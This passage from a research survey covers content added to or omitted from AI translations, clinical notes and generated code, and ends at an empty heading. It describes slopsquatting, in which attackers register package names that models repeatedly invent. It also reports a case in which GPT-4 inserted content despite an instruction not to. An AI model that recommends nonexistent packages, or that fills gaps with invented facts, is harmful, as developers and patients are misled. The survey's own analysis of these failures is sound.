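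Raunak and colleagues traced the problem to two features of the training data, one of which was memorization. To measure it, they trained ten models on random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and calculated how much better the models translated each sentence when its pair was in their training data. Then, following a test that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, they put a common word in front of each source sentence and checked whether a previously adequate translation became unrelated to the source. This happened for 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences and 1 of 100 random ones. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when they measured memorization only by exact matches with the reference.

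The other cause was mismatched training pairs. The researchers added 21,000 mismatched pairs, about 12% of the resulting training data, in several patterns. When they used 21 pairs and repeated each 1,000 times, the model translated one of the German sentences, which described an unpleasant situation, as "that is what she said." A model trained without the mismatched pairs translated that sentence correctly. When the researchers paired each of the 21 German sentences with 1,000 different English ones, the output became repetitive. Mismatched pairs can easily enter real training data because developers collect much of it from the web and match the sentences automatically.

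### How annotators label the errors

Professional annotators often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalog of translation errors that includes additions and omissions. Some papers call these overtranslation and undertranslation, but in MQM those words refer only to translations that are too specific or too vague.

MQM's addition category excludes altered facts, which affects any comparison of additions with omissions. A changed dose, for example, counts as a mistranslation. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) reports 18.5% for mistranslation, 2.6% for omission and 0.4% for addition in one set of human labels. Omissions were more than six times as common as MQM additions, but mistranslations were far more common than either, and many of them probably stated something false.

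*SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) reports that missing words or parts of sentences were the most noticeable fault in the company's early neural translations between English and French. But reviewers considered half of these omissions acceptable.

Because additions and omissions are rare in good translations, researchers need special datasets to study them. For *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), professional translators labeled the output of NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, in 18 directions. Most directions pair English with another language, including Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, which have little training data. *OTTAWA* (2024) gives the dataset's size as 2,865 examples.

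The translators graded each error by the number of words involved:

- Word-level: one or two words.
- Partial: at least three words, but not the whole sentence.
- Full: everything except perhaps one or two words.

HalOmi's annotators marked a word as hallucinated only if they could find no plausible link between it and the source, so HalOmi, like MQM, keeps mistranslations separate from added content. An error's grade does not measure its harm. For example, dropping "not" is graded only as a word-level omission, even if it reverses a medical instruction.

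In every direction, at least 3% of the translations contained hallucinations and at least 17% contained omissions. Dale and colleagues deliberately included many translations that automatic detectors had rated as suspicious, so these are not natural error rates. They counted a translation with both errors as a hallucination only.

### Detecting additions and omissions

Dale and colleagues tested whether detectors ranked worse translations as more suspicious. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. For hallucinations, the best scores were 0.89 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.79 for those with little. Scores for omissions were generally lower, but the two tests were not quite equivalent because the omission test excluded all translations with hallucinations, which were often the worst ones.

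The most useful signals also differed between hallucinations and omissions. A low average probability for the model's own output was a reliable warning sign of hallucination. The best detector for omissions measured how much each source word had contributed to the translation, since an omitted word should contribute little. Most tools that relied on a separate model did much worse on languages with little data, and one of them performed close to chance on those languages.

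Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, introduced a detection method called contrastive conditioning, which needs no reference translation. It tests for an omission in four steps:

1. A parser divides the source sentence into phrases that could be missing from the translation.
2. A translation model computes the average log-probability of the existing translation, given the full source.
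3. The program deletes one phrase from the source and computes the average again.
4. If the translation has become more likely, the program reports the deleted phrase as a possible omission.

In one example, a German translation leaves out "after landing". The translation's average log-probability might be −0.9 given the full English sentence and −0.6 once the program deletes "after landing" (these numbers are invented). The translation fits the shorter sentence better, which suggests that it omits those words.

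To find additions, the program deletes phrases from the translation and checks whether the source becomes more likely given the remaining text.

Vamvas and Sennrich compared the results with human MQM labels. In the table, precision is the share of flagged segments in which a human marked the same kind of error, and recall is the share of human-marked segments that the method flagged.

| Language pair | Error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
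|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Omission | 22.3% | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| English–German | Addition | 4.0% | 15.0% | 6.3% |
| Chinese–English | Omission | 25.8% | 62.0% | 36.5% |
| Chinese–English | Addition | 1.7% | 40.6% | 3.4% |

The method found omissions more easily than additions in both language pairs, the reverse of the HalOmi result. Most of the difference lies in precision, partly because the data contained few additions, so false alarms easily outnumbered the real ones. Differences in sentence structure between the languages also caused false alarms.

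The researchers then asked linguists to examine phrases the method had flagged. In English–German, 36.3% of the flagged omissions were real, compared with 2.3% of the flagged additions. In Chinese–English, the figures were 13.8% and 1.2%. The linguists also confirmed some errors that all three original annotators had missed, so the precision figures in the table are probably a little too low. A competing detector, trained on artificial errors, was right more often when it flagged an omission (40.3% and 49.6%), but it found fewer than 10% of the omissions.

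A newer method, from Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich's *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026), detects omissions and additions about equally well. It compares the numerical representation of each word with those of the words in the other text. A source word without a close match may be an omission, and a translated word without one may be an addition. On whole documents, the best version scored 0.867 for omissions and 0.863 for additions in English–German, and 0.788 and 0.771 in Japanese–Chinese, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The similar scores make sense for translation, because nearly every part of the source should have a counterpart in the output.

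A detector with good scores of this kind can still raise many false alarms. In the two language pairs, annotators marked only 0.2% and 1.1% of the characters as omitted. If 1% of words are missing, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest will be right about only 4% of the words it flags.

LLM judges also have trouble locating errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports results from a 2025 competition in which systems had to mark the exact characters affected by translation errors of any kind. The best systems, all based on LLMs, had F1 scores of 9% to 13%, while human annotators reached 47%.

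### Error rates in translation by LLMs

Rates of added and missing content depend on the language, the length of the text and the way annotators count, so no single rate describes current systems. Studies that count additions and omissions separately mostly find more omissions. Vamvas and Sennrich cite several earlier human evaluations with the same result.

*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined LLM translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Among the translations that had drifted furthest from the expected meaning, omission or truncation was the most common major error. Grok 4.3 had 48 omissions and 13 additions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common major error was confusing who did what (6 cases), and GPT-5.5 made only nine major errors in total. These counts would be lower in a random sample because they come from translations that already looked suspicious.

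Pali texts also make omission harder to define, because scribes often abbreviated repeated passages and the LLMs sometimes left the abbreviations in place. The audit treated this as a separate kind of error, which accounted for 60 of the 169 minor errors and 11 of the 169 major ones. Counting these cases as omissions would give the same translations a higher omission rate.

Omissions are also common in translation between English and Chinese languages. In four sets of annotations from *SiniticMTError* (2025), they made up 8.3% to 21.6% of the errors. Only one model translated in each direction, so the differences may reflect the models as much as the languages.

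**Long documents.** An LLM that translates a whole document at once can skip a sentence, and nothing in the procedure makes it go back. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey, calls untranslated sentences one of the main problems with this approach. Translating sentence by sentence avoids the problem but can make the text less consistent, because the model lacks the surrounding context. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) tested a compromise in which the model translates one segment per turn, with the earlier turns in its context. For the ten longest documents, single-turn translations were clearly shorter than the human references, and the segmented approach reduced the gap.

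Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, tested how the length of the source text affects translation by seven open-weight LLMs. They split a Chinese book into pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, had the models translate each piece into English, and counted the sentences in either text that had no match in the other. For most models, quality fell sharply at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and unmatched sentences were a large part of the reason. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM-9B summarized the text instead of translating it. Qwen2.5-72B remained much more stable.

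The count of unmatched sentences combines additions and omissions, and it probably understates the omissions. When Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of the sentences from translations, their method reported only 5.8% as unmatched. When they instead deleted source sentences, leaving 10% of the translated sentences unsupported, it reported 11.2%. Existing automatic scores did worse, and a leading one, MetricX-24, changed only slightly when one or two sentences were missing or added.

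The models in that test date from 2024, and some larger models benefit from seeing the whole document. In *OpenWHO* (2025), a study of health texts, Gemini and DeepSeek matched the reference wording better when they translated whole documents instead of single sentences. A second quality score showed no measurable gain. But *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) still lists omissions among the problems LLMs have with very long documents.

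**Low-resource languages.** When a model knows little of the source language, it can invent the entire output. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined LLM translations into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages that all the tested models translated poorly. The models were especially likely to invent content when translating medical conversations, and in many cases they made up the entire set. Some outputs were on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, some were built around a single recognized word, and others added invented material to a real translation. A made-up medical conversation on the right topic is particularly dangerous because it looks relevant. The analysis was preliminary and covered only a few languages.

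In *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), the older GPT-3.5 tended to write too much in African languages other than Swahili, while a version of LLaMAX3 trained on single sentences often wrote too little.

Newer models still translate languages with little data worse than widely used ones. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a series of languages. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 91.0 on an MQM-based quality score for the languages with the most data and 75.4 for African and South American languages with little data. The next-best model scored 43.7 on the latter group. The score does not show how much of the decline came from additions and how much from omissions.

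### What a reader of the translation can see

Someone who knows only the target language can judge whether a translation reads well, but not whether it matches the source. One English text in HalOmi says that the discovery of a pharaoh's tomb in 1922 made him a celebrity, and that the tomb had escaped the looting many others suffered. The Spanish translation contains only the first statement. Because it is a correct and complete sentence, someone reading only the Spanish has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

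Additions are just as hard to notice. In another example, the model translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo." Because "amigo" is natural Spanish, a reader can tell that the speaker never said it only by checking the English.

The model generates each word to follow smoothly from the ones before it, so the translation stays grammatical even where content is missing or invented. Dale and colleagues excluded garbled translations from HalOmi partly because a reader can recognize them without the source, whereas a fluent addition or omission can mislead the reader into trusting the translation.

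Some errors leave traces, such as repeated phrases, words in the wrong language or a reference to "the second method" when the text has described only one. A reader who has the original but doesn't understand its language can still compare the number of paragraphs, and perhaps the names and figures. That might reveal a missing page or a changed dose, but it would not reveal that the translation had left out the word "not".

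## Summaries and clinical notes: how often each error occurs and how serious it is

A transcript or translation should keep nearly everything in its source, but a summary has to drop most of it, so a model can omit important facts by choosing poorly. Suppose a hospital record contains 60 facts, the patient's next doctor needs 12 of them, and the summary has room for 12. If the model keeps 10 of the needed facts and 2 trivial ones, the summary has 2 omissions, although every sentence in it is true. If the summary has room for only 8 facts, it will leave out at least 4 that the doctor needs, whichever facts the model chooses.

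Additions often arise when the source contains less than the output normally would. A discharge summary usually gives a diagnosis, a follow-up appointment and advice on when to return to the hospital. If the doctor's note does not mention follow-up, the model can still add typical follow-up advice, much as Whisper predicts "thank you" during a silence. The added advice may be medically sensible even though nobody gave it to this patient.

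Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found this effect by accident. They asked GPT-4 to summarize doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits, after software had blanked out details that might identify the patients, along with some medical details. Although the prompt told it not to add information, GPT-4 filled in missing text 15 times, the most common kind of hallucination in the study. It also reported specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged (11 times) and invented advice about when to return (7 times).

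### How often each error occurs

Asgari and colleagues tested 18 configurations on 25 consultations each. Most of the configurations were different ways of getting GPT-4 to write a note from a consultation transcript. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

The overall rates, 1.47% of note sentences for hallucinations and 3.45% of transcript sentences for omissions, are averages over good and bad configurations, so they do not describe any one system. One configuration produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes documentation software for doctors, and their starting prompts came from its product.

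Williams and colleagues counted summaries with errors instead of sentences with errors. Of GPT-4's emergency summaries, 42% had at least one hallucination and 47% had at least one omission. The reviewers classed statements that contradicted the doctor's note separately, as inaccuracies, and found them in 10%. Only a third of the summaries had no errors. The older GPT-3.5 did worse, with hallucinations in 64%, omissions in 50% and inaccuracies in 36%. It also wrote longer summaries (a median of 370 words against 235), so extra length alone did not prevent omissions.

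The hallucination rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, where the notes have no blanked-out text. When the researchers disregarded invented follow-up advice and guesses about blanked-out text, the share of error-free GPT-4 summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

Human summaries have errors too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares accounts of 100 hospital stays by GPT-4 Turbo with those by the patients' own doctors. Reviewers, who did not know which was which, found an average of 2.91 errors in the model's accounts and 1.82 in the doctors'. In an earlier version of the paper, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) gave the figures by type:

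| Errors per account | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Omissions explain most of the gap. The difference in hallucinations could be due to chance, and some of the doctors' "hallucinations" may have been true but missing from the record. Reviewers rated the two sets about equally for overall quality, but found the model's accounts more concise and less comprehensive. Subramanian also worked for Ambience Healthcare, a company that sells AI scribes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch hospital's 2025 comparison of 292 pairs of summaries, similarly found the AI versions less complete, more concise and about as correct as the physicians'.

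AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft a note for the doctor to sign. Most audits find that omissions are the scribes' most common error. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read scripts, based on real visits, to two commercial scribes and then checked the notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes and found that omissions made up 76.3% of errors. The share was highest, at 86.3%, in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), which tested notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts.

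Shorter notes do not necessarily contain fewer additions. One scribe in the test by Anderson and colleagues produced notes averaging 271 words, while the other four averaged 446 to 516. It omitted 34.1% of the key facts, compared with 13.3% to 18.7% for the others, and its rate of commission errors was 6.9% of key facts, compared with 0.9% to 1.9%. It was the only free product in the test, so its short notes may not be the cause of either problem.

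Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found a very different mix of errors. They ran 142 consultations without real patients through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. An LLM searched each note 12 times, flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two LLMs from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled any disagreement. The remaining 618 findings were in 177 notes (31.3%). The share of affected notes ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three products.

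Of these findings, 62.8% were added or incorrect statements and 23.1% were omissions. Two clinicians checked separate random samples of the findings; one upheld 20 of 21 and the other upheld 12 of 12. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have supplied some of the names and dates they made up. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of affected notes to 24.8%. Fox gives an address at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so the researchers may benefit from demand for audits, although they had no scribe to promote.

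Additions can also outnumber omissions when the system has few choices about what to include. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with vision and audio input documented the medications of simulated patients. It made 36 commission errors and 10 omissions in 2,160 data points. The details to record included each medicine's name, strength and dosing directions, so the scribe did not have to decide whether to include them.

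Doctors sometimes omit more than models do. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and seven doctors to summarize simulated patient records in about 100 words. Reviewers thought GPT-4 was better at including important information. But they agreed that a summary was free of superfluous content in only 40.5% of ratings for GPT-4, compared with 91.9% for the doctors. The reviewers were the same seven doctors. None rated their own summaries, but they correctly guessed whether a person or GPT-4 had written the text about 90% of the time.

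Most of this evidence is medical, and the balance between fabrications and omissions may differ in other fields. Which error is more common can also depend on the model, even on the same task. In Santillana's Formula 1 test on Portuguese prompts, grok-4.3's errors were mostly omissions, while claude-sonnet-4-6 had a slightly higher rate of unsupported statements than of missing facts.

### Where in a note the errors fall

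Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These appear to be percentages of all hallucinations, including minor ones. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the patient's current problem, 35% their medical, medication, family or social history, and 10% explanations and plans.

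In the emergency summaries, most of GPT-4's hallucinations were in the plan or in a category for other events during the visit. Omissions were most common in the physical examination (20% of summaries) and the history of the complaint (10%). Both studies fit the explanation above. Plans tend to follow a formula, so a model can predict what one should contain, whereas histories and examinations are full of details that it must select from.

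Fox and colleagues also found many errors that were plausible guesses. When a patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. The patient had chest pain, so the false entry could have led a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needed. When a patient's name was inaudible, another scribe used the name of a chemotherapy drug in its place. In a telephone consultation, the clinician said they could not examine the patient, but the note described a physical examination of a rash. Scribes also recorded planned tests as completed.

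All 53 findings in a group of missing diagnoses came from one scribe. In one case, the clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. The problem occurred with both note templates tested, which suggests that the product's format was at fault.

### How prompts changed both rates

Asgari and colleagues compared several ways of generating notes from the same 25 consultations:

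| Method | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with revised instructions | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Extract a list of facts, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed data format, first version | 4 or fewer | 61 | 130 |
| Fixed data format, final version | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The revised instructions required the model to include all important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and always to record whether the patient had drug allergies. The model also had to preserve quantities and write "unknown" when the transcript did not give the status of a problem. These instructions specify what belongs in a note, which leaves fewer choices to the model. The final version of the fixed format had similar rules.

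Extracting facts first made both errors much more common. This may be because the model wrote the final note from its own list of facts, so it could lose or distort information at both steps, but the study did not test this explanation.

In most of these comparisons, hallucinations and omissions rose or fell together, so a better prompt can reduce one without increasing the other. The revised prompt did, however, produce slightly more hallucinations than the company's original prompt while reducing omissions. Most of the new hallucinations were minor.

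The improvements may be smaller on new consultations, because the researchers adjusted the prompts after seeing the errors on these 25 and then measured the results on the same 25. With so few notes, a fall from four major hallucinations to one could also be due to chance.

### Why published rates disagree

Reported hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. The lowest figure is the one from Asgari and colleagues, who counted by sentence. If a note has *n* sentences and each has a probability *p* of containing a hallucination, the probability that the note contains at least one is:

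1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Their notes averaged 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% per sentence means that about 35% of notes would contain a hallucination. The same formula works for omissions, using the average of 110 sentences per transcript. The rates from this one study then look very different depending on how one counts:

| Counting rule | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |
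| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Notes with at least one (estimate) | 35% | 98% |
| Notes with at least one major error (estimate) | 17% | 47% |

The estimates assume that errors are spread randomly across notes. But errors cluster, especially in the worst configurations, so the true shares of affected notes are probably lower.

Counted by document, the 35% hallucination rate in Asgari and colleagues' study is not far from the 42% in the emergency summaries. Their omission rate is much higher, at 98% compared with 47%, because they included many minor omissions. Counting only major omissions lowers their rate to 47%. The exact match is a coincidence, but the drop shows how much the omission rate depends on which omissions are considered important.

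Each team also had its own way of deciding which information was important. Asgari and colleagues had doctors go through the transcript sentence by sentence. Reviewers of the emergency summaries listed any relevant information they thought was missing, while Anderson and colleagues used a prepared list of key facts for each case. Before discussing their answers, the emergency reviewers agreed slightly less often about omissions (91.9%) than about hallucinations (93.6%) or inaccuracies (95.8%).

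Studies also disagree about when a fact counts as missing. The LLMs that checked findings for Fox and colleagues accepted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. This accounted for 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined. Schumacher and colleagues' MED-OMIT checks a single section, so an allergy recorded in the wrong place could count as an omission.

The choice of reviewer and the instructions can have an even larger effect. Fox and colleagues compared several ways of judging 1,295 of their possible errors, from 115 notes. Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a finding if there was any defensible reason to do so, while under the lenient one it had to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

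| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with an accepted error | Omissions among accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The first and last rows have the same notes, evidence and model. Changing only the instruction raised the share of flawed notes from 27.8% to 96.5%.

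Neither figure is the true error rate, but the headline rate of 31.3% is probably somewhat low. The two clinicians also reviewed 13 findings that the models had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. This is weak evidence that the rate is too low, because the clinicians accepted nearly everything the researchers showed them.

A strict reviewer also rejects omissions more readily than additions. The models accepted 24.6% of the possible fabrications and 6.1% of the possible omissions. They could check a fabricated fact against the transcript but could often dismiss a missing one as unimportant. If they had accepted omissions at the same rate as fabrications, the omission search alone would have produced more than 300 findings instead of 78.

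Strict reviewing does not fully explain why Fox and colleagues found a smaller share of omissions than the other audits. Omissions made up only 31.1% of the possible errors in the sample, so their share would have been well below 54% even if reviewers had accepted every possible error. The initial search must also have lowered the share, because it included separate checks for ten other kinds of error, such as wrong doses and text under the wrong heading, which human reviewers may not notice or bother to list.

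The products also differ. Biro and colleagues used the same scripts and rules for both scribes, and the omission shares were still 29 percentage points apart.

Rates are closer when researchers count the same thing. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. They cite a pilot study by Taylor and colleagues in which doctors reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. The two studies' methods otherwise differed so much that the similar rates may be a coincidence. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those using AI scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. These estimates depend on what each doctor notices and considers an error.

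These choices give companies a way to report a lower error rate without improving the product. Fox and colleagues cite a study by one vendor's research team in which the share of notes flagged for errors fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when clinically reasonable inferences counted as supported. Under such a rule, many of the plausible guesses described above would not count as errors. Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. Because one rule applied to both sets of notes, the comparison is more informative than the 31% alone.

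### How serious the errors are

Researchers usually grade an error by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. The studies that graded both kinds disagree about which is worse on average:

| Study | Hallucinations | Inaccuracies | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues: share graded major | 44% | Not a separate category | 16.7% |
| Emergency summaries: average harm from 0 to 7 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
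| Discharge accounts by GPT-4 Turbo: average harm from 0 to 7 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.65 |

The counting rules probably explain part of the disagreement. Asgari and colleagues recorded 1,426 minor omissions, which lowered the share of omissions graded major. In the emergency summaries, many hallucinations were standard follow-up advice that was often appropriate for the patient, and this lowered the average harm for hallucinations. The averages in that study also reflect the judgment of the single doctor who graded the harm.

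The total number of serious errors is more consistent, with omissions accounting for most of them in each study. Asgari and colleagues found more than three times as many major omissions (286) as major hallucinations (84), even though each omission was less likely to be major. Omissions made up five of the six errors in GPT-4 Turbo's discharge accounts that could have caused permanent harm, and all five such errors in the doctors' accounts. In the test of five scribes, 9 of the 13 most severe errors (69%) involved omissions. That is slightly less than the omission share of all errors, so omissions made up most of the severe errors mainly because they were so common.

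Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly affect treatment or safety. That share is a poor guide to how serious errors typically are, because the earlier steps had removed most of the minor ones.

Errors in GPT-4 Turbo's discharge summaries were about as harmful on average as errors in doctors' summaries (1.35 against 1.34). But the model made more errors, and reviewers gave its summaries a higher overall harm score (0.84 against 0.36). Both overall scores are below 1, the level for mild distress or inconvenience.

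Averages this low can hide a few dangerous errors of either kind. The most harmful error in the emergency summaries was a hallucination in which GPT-4 filled a blank with vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. The next two were omissions, one of a stroke alert and one of an eye pressure measurement.

Anderson and colleagues found only one error that carried a risk of death, and it combined an alteration with an omission. A doctor had ordered immediate hospital admission and a specific antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The note changed this to considering admission and starting antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection, and it left out the drug and the dose.

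## Code generation: invented dependencies and missing requirements

A computer can run generated code, which exposes some errors before anyone compares the code with its specification. Translations and clinical notes have no equivalent test. Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that transfers money between bank accounts. The specification requires that the amount is positive, that the sender's balance covers it, that only an account's owner can send money from it, and that the bank keeps a record. The model writes:

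```python
from made_up_ledger import record

def transfer(sender, receiver, amount):
    if sender.balance < amount:
        raise ValueError("Insufficient funds")
    sender.balance -= amount
    receiver.balance += amount
    record(sender, receiver, amount)
```

The library on the first line does not exist, so Python stops with an error before any money moves. Once a programmer replaces it with a real library, the function passes the obvious tests. If Alice has $50 and Bob has $80, a transfer of $30 from Alice leaves them with $20 and $110, and a transfer of $60 fails for lack of funds.

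But Alice can also send Bob −$100. That passes the balance check, because 50 is not less than −100. Subtracting −100 raises her balance to $150, and adding −100 lowers Bob's to −$20, so she has taken $100 from him. Python raises no error, and every test passes unless one tries a negative amount.

### Which tools expose which errors

| Error | Example in the transfer function | What can expose it |
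|---|---|---|
| Addition: invented package | The library on the first line | Installing or importing it, a compiler or a type checker |
| Addition: invented interface | A call to a function that a real library lacks | A type checker with information about the library, or running that line |
| Addition: unrequested feature | An email to the receiver | Reading the code |
| Addition: unrequested edit | A change to how another function rounds money | Tests of that function, or a list of changed lines |
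| Omission: unmet requirement | No record of the transfer | A test that looks for the record |
| Omission: unhandled case | Two simultaneous transfers that both pass the balance check | A test that runs both at once |
| Omission: missing validation | No check for negative amounts | A test with a negative amount |
| Omission: missing access check | Anyone can send money from Alice's account | A test in which Bob tries it |

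A type checker confirms that values have the right type, so it accepts −100 as a valid number. Security scanners look for known risky patterns, such as a password written into the code, but a general-purpose scanner has no information about who may spend Alice's money. Even invented interfaces can go unnoticed in Python, because it usually looks up a function only when it reaches the call. Ordinary tests may never reach a call in code that handles a rare failure.

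Published "hallucination" rates for code can include omissions as well as fabrications. The taxonomy in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025), for example, includes missing corner cases and departures from the requirements. The same program can also contain both errors. *RealBench* (2026) describes generated code that has unnecessary features but lacks important required ones, and placeholder functions that do nothing. Code that calls a placeholder can still compile because a function with the right name exists.

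### Invented package names

Programmers download much of their code as packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist.

The team had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples from programming tasks in the two languages. About half the tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, and an LLM wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers collected its install commands and asked the model twice, once showing it the code and once the task. They then looked up every name in lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm.

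Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. The lowest rates in each group were 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo and 13.63% for a small version of DeepSeek. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so most of the recommended names came from answers to the follow-up questions. Because the 19.7% is a share of recommendations, it does not mean that a fifth of the programs would fail.

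Many of the invented names recurred when the prompts were run again. The researchers chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. For 43% of the prompts, the same name came back in all ten runs, and for 39% it never came back. Different models usually invented different names, with 81% produced by only one model.

Few of the invented package names looked like typing errors. Only 13.4% of the Python ones were within one or two characters of a real name, and 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Raising the temperature produced more invented names. Excluding improbable tokens also raised the rate slightly, which suggests that an invented name is often the most probable output.

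Retraining worked much better but made the model worse at coding. When the researchers fine-tuned a larger DeepSeek model on responses with only valid packages, its rate of invented package names fell from 16.14% to 2.66%. The share of problems it solved on a standard coding test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

### When an invented name becomes real

An attacker can exploit package names that models repeatedly invent by giving popular models many programming tasks, collecting the package names that no registry contains, and uploading malicious code under one of them. When a model later recommends that name to a developer, the developer installs the attacker's package. Programmers call this slopsquatting, a term that *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces to a conversation in April 2025.

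If an attacker registers the invented ledger package and gives it a working `record` function, the error message disappears. The package installs and imports, and the transfer function passes the obvious tests. Spracklen and colleagues point out that looking the name up in the registry no longer helps either, because the name is there. A list of trusted packages could still block it, but somebody has to keep the list up to date.

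Installing a package can also run the attacker's code, so a developer who tries the install command to check whether the package exists may start the attack.

### Current rates of invented packages

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November:

| Model | Share of package mentions | Share of responses |
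|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share of affected responses partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the tasks. The rates per mention are close to those of the OpenAI models in the earlier study, and the open-weight DeepSeek model no longer stands out. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements without asking follow-up questions. The test also excluded agents that can look up packages. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can then correct the code.

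Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. With retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt, the rate fell to 11.5%.

Automatic counts of invented packages also contain false alarms. A program can correctly import `yaml` even though the package it needs is called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many such imports as inventions and relied on outdated package lists. Correcting these and other mistakes lowered every model's measured rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

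All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. Attacks through newly registered names seem rare so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the other registrations may have come from researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

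### Missing requirements

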